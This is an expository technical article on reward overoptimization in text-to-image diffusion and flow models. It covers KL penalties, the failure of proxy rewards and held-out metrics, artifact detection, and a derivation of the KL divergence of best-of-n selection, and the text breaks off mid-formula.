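# Overoptimization and KL divergence when image generators are searched, guided or trained against a reward

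## What does it mean to overoptimize an image reward?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. It is trained on a very large collection of captioned images and learns to produce pictures like them, including the dull and clumsy ones. To get better pictures, researchers add a reward model, a second network that takes an image (and usually its description) and outputs a score estimating how much people would like it. They then steer the generator toward images with higher scores. The pictures improve at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the pictures stop improving or get worse. This is called overoptimization. The generator before any steering is called the base model, and much of the subject concerns how far steering moves the output away from what the base model would produce.

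### From noise to image

Most research on this subject uses diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the stepwise procedure that later work builds on. In training, they mix a real image with a random amount of Gaussian noise and teach the network to predict the noise. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from an array of independent Gaussian random numbers, $x_T$, with no picture in it at all. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current array, and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate, rescales, and adds a small dose of fresh noise (except at the last step). Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. In symbols, one step is a draw

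$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I),$$

where the network supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$ and a preset schedule supplies $\sigma_t$, the size of the fresh noise.

All those random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, which starts from an integer called the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same image again. A new seed gives a different image, often a better or worse one, as Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2*. Drawing several images and choosing among them helps only because quality varies with the seed.

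The array is usually a compressed version of an image, called a latent, rather than the pixels themselves. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image. Denoising then takes place on the latent, which takes much less computation, and the decoder produces the pixels in a single pass at the end. A text encoder converts the prompt, the user's written description, into vectors that attention layers inside the denoising network use at every step. A generator therefore has a separate distribution of images for each prompt, and any statement about "the base distribution" applies either to one prompt or to an average over many.

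Flow models add no fresh noise during sampling, so the process is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) scaled up the version used in Stable Diffusion 3. The network outputs a velocity, and the sampler follows it from noise to image by solving an ordinary differential equation. Training uses straight lines between data $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, given by $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. *ConceptAttention* (2025), which studies the features inside such models, calls Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 diffusion models "for convenience", although both are flow models. The distinction matters little until one has to compute a KL divergence step by step.

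### The usual rewards

Several common reward models start from CLIP, an OpenAI network that maps images and captions into one vector space, so that a picture and a fitting caption land close together. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the simplest of these, an aesthetic predictor that is a linear function of an image's CLIP vector. LAION, which publishes image datasets, fitted it to ratings from 1 to 10 of synthetic images, logos and some 250,000 photographs from a photography website. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so an attractive image scores just as well if it shows the wrong thing. LAION also used the predictor to select images with a score of 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1 on that selection. That base model therefore tends to produce images with higher aesthetic scores even before anyone optimizes it against a reward.

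PickScore depends on the prompt as well as the image. To train it, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application where people typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. They fine-tuned a larger version of CLIP on 583,747 of these examples so that the chosen image gets the higher score. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, multiplied by a constant. On prompts outside the training set, PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but note that the annotators did not know what the user had in mind. They also noticed that PickScore often selects the prettier image, sometimes even when it is less faithful to the prompt.

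HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, is another fine-tuned CLIP. Its dataset contains 798,090 human choices between images for the same prompt, of which 645,090 were used for training. The images come from several generators and a collection of captioned photographs. *HPSv3* (2025), the paper on its successor, criticises the dataset for lacking high-quality photographs, which leaves the top of the quality range without examples. This gap matters more for optimization than for ordinary scoring because optimization pushes images toward the top of the range.

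*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model of the same name, which Wu and colleagues report was trained on 137,000 expert comparisons over about 9,000 prompts. According to Hong, Kao and colleagues in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model builds on BLIP, a different vision-language network, and combines image and text through attention. Object detectors such as Grounding DINO are not trained to judge taste. They find objects that match a phrase, so a detector used as a reward checks whether the things in the prompt are in the picture. A reward can also be a fixed rule, such as how well the image file compresses. That rule ignores the prompt, as the aesthetic score does.

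### Proxy reward and true objective

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, a number that a computer can calculate and maximize in place of what people care about. What people care about is called the true objective, and it is typically human judgement of the image. But people often disagree about which image is better. When Wu and colleagues asked ten people to rank the same images, agreement was 93.1% on pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% on pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards to 631 individual users of the Pick-a-Pic application. For most purposes, an average over many raters is good enough as the true objective, but small differences in that average mean little.

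A proxy reward that agrees with people most of the time can still be badly wrong about images chosen or optimized to score highly. Suppose that each score is the image's real quality plus some error, and that the error averages zero over randomly picked images. The highest-scoring image out of a thousand scores well partly because it is good and partly because its error is large and positive. The harder the selection, the more of the score can come from the error. Following the reward's gradient or training on the reward makes this worse, because both can lead to images unlike any in the reward model's training data, where nobody has checked how large the errors are.

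Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving or falls. This often happens through reward hacking, in which the generator gains proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Hong and colleagues, for example, trained a generator on HPS and got higher scores along with oversaturated, unrealistic colours. A generator can also hack the reward without yet overoptimizing it, as when it gains a few points through garish colour while its pictures still improve overall. Usage of the term also varies. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, count lost diversity as part of the problem, and human ratings of single images would not detect that loss.

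### KL divergence and the reward-tilted distribution

To compare methods one needs a measure of how far each has moved the generator. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution $p$ and the base distribution $p_{\text{base}}$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right],$$

the log of how much likelier an image has become, averaged over images from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

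For the prompt "a parrot", a base model might produce muted colours nine times in ten and vivid colours once in ten. If optimization makes the split even, the KL divergence of the new model from the base model is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats. If the new model makes only vivid parrots, the divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. If it makes only muted ones, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ nats, even though vivid parrots have disappeared. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still produces varied images. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the base and new models are swapped in the formula, the divergence is infinite in both one-sided cases.

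A standard way to keep the push in check is to charge for divergence. In place of the reward alone, one maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the price of a nat. Kim and colleagues give the solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\right).$$

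Under $p^*$, each image's probability is its base probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by $Z$ so that the total is one. This distribution maximizes the objective, which can be rewritten as $\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p = p^*$.

For the parrots, with a reward of 1 for vivid and 0 for muted, the formula gives these values:

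| Temperature α | Share of vivid parrots | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| no push | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

The derivation also implies that no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward. The tilted distribution is therefore a useful benchmark, because a method that uses more nats to reach the same reward has changed the generator more than necessary. But the reward in the formula is the proxy. If people dislike vivid parrots and the reward model wrongly scores them highly, the table describes reward hacking at the smallest KL divergence possible for that reward. The penalty limits how far the error can move the generator but doesn't correct it.

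Kim and colleagues explain that sampling from the tilted distribution is hard. Its density is known only up to the constant $Z$, and computing even the unnormalized density requires solving a differential equation for every image. Practical methods either approximate the tilted distribution or have a different target.

### Output KL and path KL

The formula for KL divergence needs the probability of a finished image, and a diffusion model does not readily supply one. A given image could have arisen along countless denoising trajectories, and its probability is an integral over all of them. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, ran into this when they wanted to penalize divergence during training, and they fell back on an upper bound. If both models start from the same Gaussian noise, then

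$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{t-1}|x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the output KL, the divergence between final images. The right side is the path KL, the divergence between whole trajectories, and it is always at least as large as the output KL.

The path KL is easy to calculate because each step is Gaussian. When the new model and the base model use the same noise size $\sigma_t$ and differ only in the mean, one step costs

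$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t)-\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

the squared shift of the mean over twice the variance. A shift of one standard deviation in a single number costs half a nat. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation costs 0.005 nats, which sounds negligible, but a latent with 10,000 numbers, each shifted by that much, costs 50 nats per step, and fifty such steps cost 2,500. The same shift is also dearer late in sampling if the schedule makes $\sigma_t$ small there.

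Figures of that size can greatly overstate the change in the images. Suppose the new model nudges the latent at one step and exactly undoes the effect at the next. The path KL counts both nudges, but the final images have the same distribution as before, so the output KL is zero. The path KL is an upper bound on the output KL, so penalizing it limits both, but a large path KL is only weak evidence that the images have changed much. For the same reason, a method whose path KL exceeds another method's output KL is not necessarily the more extreme of the two.

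Both conditions behind the calculation can fail. A method that alters the starting noise adds a term to the KL. In a flow model with no fresh noise, $\sigma_t$ is zero, so any nonzero shift makes the per-step KL infinite. The output KL may still be finite, but finding it requires a different calculation or adding noise back into the sampler.

### Five ways to push

Best-of-n draws n independent images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its divergence depends almost entirely on n. Particle methods, chiefly sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), denoise several candidates together, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Other methods use the reward's gradient during sampling without changing the weights. Gradient guidance nudges each denoising step, while noise optimization repeatedly adjusts the starting noise until the finished image scores higher. Reinforcement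 learning changes the weights, treating each denoising step as an action and the final image's score as the reward, so it needs only the score. Reward backpropagation also changes the weights, but it uses the reward's gradient, passed back through the denoising steps.

An explicit α is optional in most of these methods. Without one, a method's other settings may still limit the KL divergence it can reach, and that limit is its implicit KL budget. For best-of-n, the budget depends only on n, whereas a long training run without a penalty may have no useful limit.

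## What do overoptimized images look like, and which measurements detect them?

Different rewards damage images in different ways. Preference rewards such as HPS and PickScore tend to produce saturated colours and vivid backgrounds. Object detectors tend to produce scenes with little in them besides the named objects. Both produce misshapen and duplicated objects. This damage is fairly easy to spot by eye, but researchers usually compare thousands of images using automatic scores, many of which don't detect it.

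### The visible signs

When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, its colours became garish, and it placed objects less accurately and drew them less faithfully. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how PickScore, HPS and CLIP-based rewards in general also push generators toward oversaturated colour.

Detector rewards have nearly the opposite effect. GenEval, a benchmark that many researchers also use as a reward, uses an object detector and fixed rules to check whether an image matches the objects, counts, colours and positions in its prompt. An empty background doesn't lower the score. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on GenEval alone often simplifies the composition and removes the background, and that this kind of hacking can begin very early in training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues,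 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, when trained on GenEval, produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds and ripples like those heavy image compression leaves around edges.

A third common reward runs text-recognition software (OCR) on the image and checks the result against the words in the prompt. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that when the open model FLUX.1-dev trains on this reward for too long, the lettering grows very large and the rest of the picture looks unnatural. They also found that the software gives low scores to some good images. In one example, a human could see that the text was correct, but it was too slanted for the software to read correctly, so the image received half the full score.

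Structural faults are less tied to the reward. Hong and colleagues found them under every reward they tried, with examples such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. *MagicMirror* (2025), a dataset of human-labelled flaws, sorts these faults into anatomy (of people, animals or objects), attributes such as colour and proportion, and interactions between subjects. Structural faults alone are weak evidence of overoptimization, because base models produce them too. Hong and colleagues don't count how often the faults occurred before and after training, so their results show that none of the rewards removed the faults, but not that the rewards caused them.

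### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues experimented with Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that generates an image token by token instead of denoising it. They trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps each. The four rewards were HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM (a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. During training they tracked these scores and several others that no run was maximizing.

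Training on a reward mostly improved that reward and similar ones. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward steadily, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (an automatic rating of image quality) declined. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the generator got worse at including the right objects and matching the prompt. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores collapsed soon afterwards. PickScore, UnifiedReward (a multimodal language model that rates images) and VQAScore (which asks a model whether the image shows what the prompt describes) did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated and unreal.

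Whether the pictures got worse overall seems to depend on the base model. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the finished models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. Training on HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45 and its overall rating from 0.28 to 0.36. For the larger one, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and the overall rating from 0.47 to 0.45. If GPT-4o's ratings are roughly right, both models hacked the reward but only the larger one was overoptimized. The larger model may have declined because it started with higher ratings, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

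### Clean and flawed images side by side

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to find out why the rewards fail to detect structural faults. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A useful reward should score the clean image higher. The accuracy column counts a tie as half a success.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
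|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from guessing here, and the aesthetic score and MANIQA do slightly worse. Grounding DINO and ORM each tie on about seven pairs in ten, but usually score the clean image higher in the rest. The clean and flawed images may also differ in colour or composition, so a low accuracy doesn't prove that a score rewards the flaws themselves, but it does mean that a high score isn't evidence that an image is free of flaws.

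One of the pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", shows how much this matters to a method that maximizes the score. HPS gives the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. Best-of-n choosing between these two would always keep the flawed image. For the reward-tilted distribution, He and colleagues write out the odds between any two images:

$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x^1)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x^1)-r(x^2)}{\alpha}\right).$$

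If the base model were equally likely to generate either image, a temperature of 0.02 would make the flawed image about 23 times as likely as the clean one.

If a reward gives clean and flawed images the same score, best-of-n leaves flaws about as common as they were in the base model, unless they correlate with something the reward does measure. Training can make flaws more common, because the weights can drift toward flawed images without lowering the reward. Even ImageReward, the best of the existing scores, ranked the flawed image higher in 62 pairs, so it would probably reduce flaws under light selection but less reliably under strong optimization.

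### A reward for the absence of artifacts

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues add an extra reward, ArtifactReward, to the existing one during training. It uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. They ask the model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

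An automatic procedure optimizes only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. It starts from a plain question, collects images that the model misjudges, generates criticisms of the wording from those errors and uses them to rewrite the question. It then keeps the versions that best predict the labels and repeats. One resulting question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, odd placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate style.

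ArtifactReward ranked the clean image first in 161 of the 202 pairs, with 2 ties, for an accuracy of 80%. Adding it to HPS training raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one, well above the larger base model's 0.55. The aesthetic rating fell for both models (from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller one), as one would expect if some of the earlier gain came from exaggerated colour. Adding ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards also improved realism. On a second benchmark most changes were small, and the total score didn't improve for the larger model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

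The evidence that ArtifactReward helps comes only from automatic judges. Hong and colleagues didn't ask people to compare images from runs with and without it. They also don't say whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the roughly 200 images used to tune the question, and if the two sets overlap, the 80% figure overstates its accuracy on new images. ArtifactReward still ranks 39 of the pairs the wrong way round, and because it is another proxy, a generator trained against it can learn to exploit its errors. It probably helps, since several judges agree that it does, but nobody has shown how well it works in a long or aggressive run.

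### Held-out rewards

The usual check for overoptimization is a held-out reward, a reward model that the run does not maximize. If the training reward rises while the held-out one falls, the gain is suspect. He and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval with no KL penalty:

| Measure | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (the training reward) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
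| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 6.73 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.92 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 15.6 |

Most of the held-out scores fall, so the check works in this case. But CLIPScore, which measures how close the image and its prompt lie in CLIP's vector space, rises slightly, so a researcher who used only CLIPScore would have reported a small improvement. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with UnifiedReward, which separately rates prompt alignment, coherence and style. In a FLUX.1 model that had badly hacked GenEval, coherence fell from 3.62 to 3.51 and style from 3.24 to 3.09, but alignment rose from 3.30 to 3.45. When the reward measures prompt alignment, a held-out score that also measures it can easily move with the reward.

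The main weakness of held-out rewards is that many have similar origins and so similar blind spots. PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, for example, all build on CLIP. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) finds that HPSv2 gives results very similar to PickScore's, and that CLIP's are broadly similar too. Agreement among such related rewards is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated ones. If a generator trained on HPS also scores well on the aesthetic score, both scores may be high because of colour.

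Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured this kind of bias using human labels of whether images were correct for their prompts. The model was trained on GenEval's detector-based reward, and the judge applied GenEval's rules with a different detector. It passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images, but only 78.9% of the correct images a picker chose from the base model's output. The gap was mostly on prompts with colours, where the judge used the same CLIP colour classifier as the reward. The gap remained when Bhatnagar substituted a colour classifier trained elsewhere, so avoiding shared components isn't enough to make a judge fair.

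The average of a held-out score may also barely change when image quality falls, if strong generators all score near the top of its range. *CAST* (2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong recent generators and found average PickScores between 0.887 and 0.907 on the scale it used, with a spread within each model of under 5% of the average. The spread for GenEval 2, a newer test that checks each element of the prompt separately, was around 20%. These percentages are only a rough comparison, since adding a constant to every PickScore would change its percentage without changing any ranking.

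A held-out reward also must not be used anywhere in the run. The method from He and colleagues uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward during training to decide which images to penalize, but their results list both as unseen metrics. Although neither is a direct training target, gains on them are weaker evidence than gains on HPSv3, which plays no part in training.

Newer reward models may close some of the gap. Annotators for HPSv3++, the follow-up to *HPSv3*, chose the best and worst of six images. They had to put severe structural errors ahead of milder signs of AI generation when judging flaws, and they could not choose an image with clear structural collapse as the best. Training on such data should make a reward model more sensitive to structural faults than HPS was in the 202 pairs, but the model may lose that sensitivity when a generator optimizes against it.

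Mao and colleagues use a check that needs no second reward model. They compare the average training reward of the generated images with that of high-quality reference images made with a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. They treat a higher average for the generated images as a sign of possible hacking. The check is easy to run, but it misses hacking that begins while scores are still below those of the references, and it would give a false positive if the generator really did become better than the references.

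### Diversity and distance from the base model

Scores for single images don't detect a loss of diversity, so He and colleagues measure diversity separately. They generate a group of images for a prompt, convert each one to a feature vector with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and average the cosine distance over all pairs. In their GenEval run, this average fell by more than a quarter.

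Diversity can fall because a model has improved. If a prompt asks for five apples and the base model often draws four or seven, a model that counts correctly will produce more similar images. Diversity can also stay high when images are damaged, because broken images tend to look unlike one another. He and colleagues' training method therefore rewards diversity only for images that score above their group's average, so that the generator isn't rewarded for producing strange pictures.

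Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images as wholes. It passes both through an image-recognition network, summarizes each set's features by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma+\Sigma_{\text{base}}-2(\Sigma\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})^{1/2}\right).$$

Researchers often compute FID against real photographs. When computed against the base model's output instead, it measures how far optimization has moved the images. As with KL divergence, a large change may be an improvement. Rare faults hardly affect FID, since an extra arm in one image out of fifty barely shifts the mean or covariance of the image features. FID also usually pools images over many prompts, which can hide a collapse within individual prompts. A generator that draws a single fixed picture for each of 10,000 prompts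 still produces 10,000 different pictures, and their overall spread may look normal. Two batches from the same unchanged model give a nonzero FID, so a small value is hard to interpret without that baseline.

### Artifact classifiers and model judges

Artifact classifiers such as ArtifactReward look for flaws directly. ArtifactReward relies on a general vision-language model and gets a fifth of the pairs wrong, which gives some idea of how reliable such classifiers are. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can locate and describe the flaws they report. For each flawed image, human annotators recorded the type of artifact, its location, a box around it and a sentence of evidence. The model has to pick the right location, box and description from several plausible options. These extra questions matter because a model can correctly report an artifact for a bad reason, and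 may then fail on images unlike those in the test.

Optimization tends to produce such images. In Bhatnagar's experiment, one vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the base model, and a similar one judged both the picked images and those from the trained model. The judge accepted 95% of the correct images from both sources. Among images that people had labelled wrong, it accepted 34.7% of the picked ones and 18.8% of those from the trained model. The picker had already filtered out mistakes that such models detect, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were ones they miss. These labels concern correctness for the prompt, not visual flaws, but the same problem should arise for any artifact classifier that resembles the reward. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or checking the selected images by hand.

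### Human votes and the missing artifact counts

Human raters can notice damage that the reward misses. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for flow models, and the score rose from 21.70 to 22.82. Twelve expert raters then compared images from the trained and base models on 100 prompts, with three raters per comparison. They rated the trained model lower on image quality, which included sound structure and the absence of artifacts.

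The wording of the question matters because asking only which image is better mixes aesthetics with image quality. Mao and colleagues' method, which keeps retraining the reward model during the run, beat the base model in 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics when they trained it on PickScore, but they still report some loss of image quality.

Wang and colleagues' study gives perhaps the clearest example of overoptimization as judged by people. Participants chose the best image among the FLUX.1 base model and three versions trained on the text-recognition reward. Two of those came from Flow-GRPO, one at a reward of 0.87 and one at 0.95. The 0.87 version won on quality 17.9% of the time and the 0.95 version 8.1%, against 33.1% for the base model. On text accuracy, which the reward is supposed to measure, participants called the trained versions a tie 82.6% of the time. Most of the extra reward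 seems to have brought no improvement that participants could see, and image quality fell.

Users sometimes prefer a model's images after reward training. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a public arena where users choose between anonymous images from competing models. The model's rating for image editing rose from 1256 to 1349 after reinforcement learning. The developers reported this result themselves, but the votes came from users. Users vote only on which image they prefer overall, so a model can win more votes while drawing more bad hands or less varied pictures.

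Counting flaws would be more informative, but it is hard to do reliably. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators disagreed substantially when they rated images for realism and freedom from artifacts on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed more when they marked the faulty regions with a brush instead, and the results stabilized with about four annotators.

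Several groups now have people mark flaws in this way. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), twelve annotators outlined flaws in images from 13 generators. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) provides 6,025 images with 27,507 marked distortions, or 4.6 per image, but the images were selected from an existing collection, so the figure is not a rate for any one generator. Human counts of flaws in the same generator before and after reward training are scarce. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports over 200 papers building on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, yet claims that reward training adds structural flaws still rest mostly on example images, automatic scores and votes about overall quality.

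## How far does best-of-n selection move a generator from its base model?

The KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the base model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, whatever the prompt, reward or base model. This bound is 1.84 nats for the best of 16 images and 5.91 for the best of 1,000. The divergence equals the bound if scores never tie. If they often tie, as with a pass-or-fail reward, it can be much smaller.

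### Deriving the divergence

For a single prompt, let $F(r)$ be the share of the base model's images that score $r$ or less. An image with $F(r) = 0.9$ is at the 90th percentile of what the base model produces. We assume for now that scores are continuous, so two independent images never tie.

For best-of-n to return a particular image $x$, one of the draws must produce it and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The draws are independent, so the others all score lower with probability $F(r(x))^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, which adds a factor of $n$. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the resulting density:

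$$p_n(x) = n\,F(r(x))^{n-1}\,p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The original argument was about text, but it applies to any generator. With $n = 16$, the highest-scoring images become almost 16 times as likely as before, and an image at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely. Images below about the 83rd percentile become less likely, and a median image becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence is the log of this density ratio, averaged over selected images:

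$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_n}\big[\log F(r(x))\big].$$

To work out the average, write $u = F(r(x))$ for an image's percentile as a fraction. Over the base model's images, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, since a tenth of them lie in the top tenth, and so on. The selected image has the largest of $n$ such numbers. The largest is below $u$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The average log is then

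$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \Big[u^n\log u - \frac{u^n}{n}\Big]_0^1 = -\frac{1}{n},$$

and substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Images drawn, n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of keeping only the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

The last column is $\log n$, the KL divergence that would result from keeping only the top $1/n$ of the distribution, since each remaining image would become exactly $n$ times as likely. Best-of-n moves the generator less because a batch may contain nothing from the top $1/n$. At $n = 16$ this happens in about 36% of batches, and the selected image then comes from further down the distribution.

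Each doubling of $n$ adds slightly less than 0.69 nats, so large divergences require many samples. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. At two seconds per image, that would take 33 hours for one prompt. The choice of $n$ sets an implicit KL budget, which can be calculated before generating anything. Gui and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods with an explicit penalty, which have to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Accurate estimates are difficult in high dimensions, and an optimizer can exploit the errors.

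The derivation uses only the ranking of the images, so doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, changes neither the winner nor the divergence. Doubling the scores does change the reward-tilted distribution, unless the temperature doubles too. Best-of-n is also a reward-tilted distribution, but for a different reward. Since $F^{n-1} = \exp((n-1)\log F)$, it tilts the base model by $\log F(r)$ at a temperature of $1/(n-1)$. It therefore exactly solves the KL-penalized problem in which the reward is the log of an image's percentile, not its score.

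The divergence also doesn't depend on what the reward measures. If the reward were a checksum of the pixels, which is effectively arbitrary, best-of-16 would still move the distribution by about 1.84 nats, though nobody could see any difference in the images.

### From an equality to an upper bound

OpenAI presented the formula as exact for distributions with no point masses, where no single outcome has positive probability. But most researchers who used it were studying language models, which choose from a finite vocabulary and can easily give the same short answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, list six works going back to 2020 that treat the formula as an equality, and prove that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes the equality as an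 earlier claim that two later proofs corrected.

Beirami and colleagues' simplest counterexample is a fair coin. The model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the output itself. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}), \qquad h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

This never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, because once the answer is almost always 1, further draws change nothing. But the formula gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and grows without limit as $n$ increases.

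The general case works the same way. We can rank the possible outcomes from lowest to highest reward and lay them end to end on the line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its base probability. An outcome that covers the stretch from $a$ to $b$ wins with probability $b^n - a^n$. In the continuous case, the density ratio $nu^{n-1}$ rises along that stretch, but here the outcome has a single ratio, the average of $nu^{n-1}$ over the stretch. Replacing varying ratios with their average can only lower the KL divergence, because $w\log w$ is convex.

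Beirami and colleagues also bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence:

$$\text{gap} \le 2n(n-1)\sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)^2 \le 2n(n-1)\,\delta,$$

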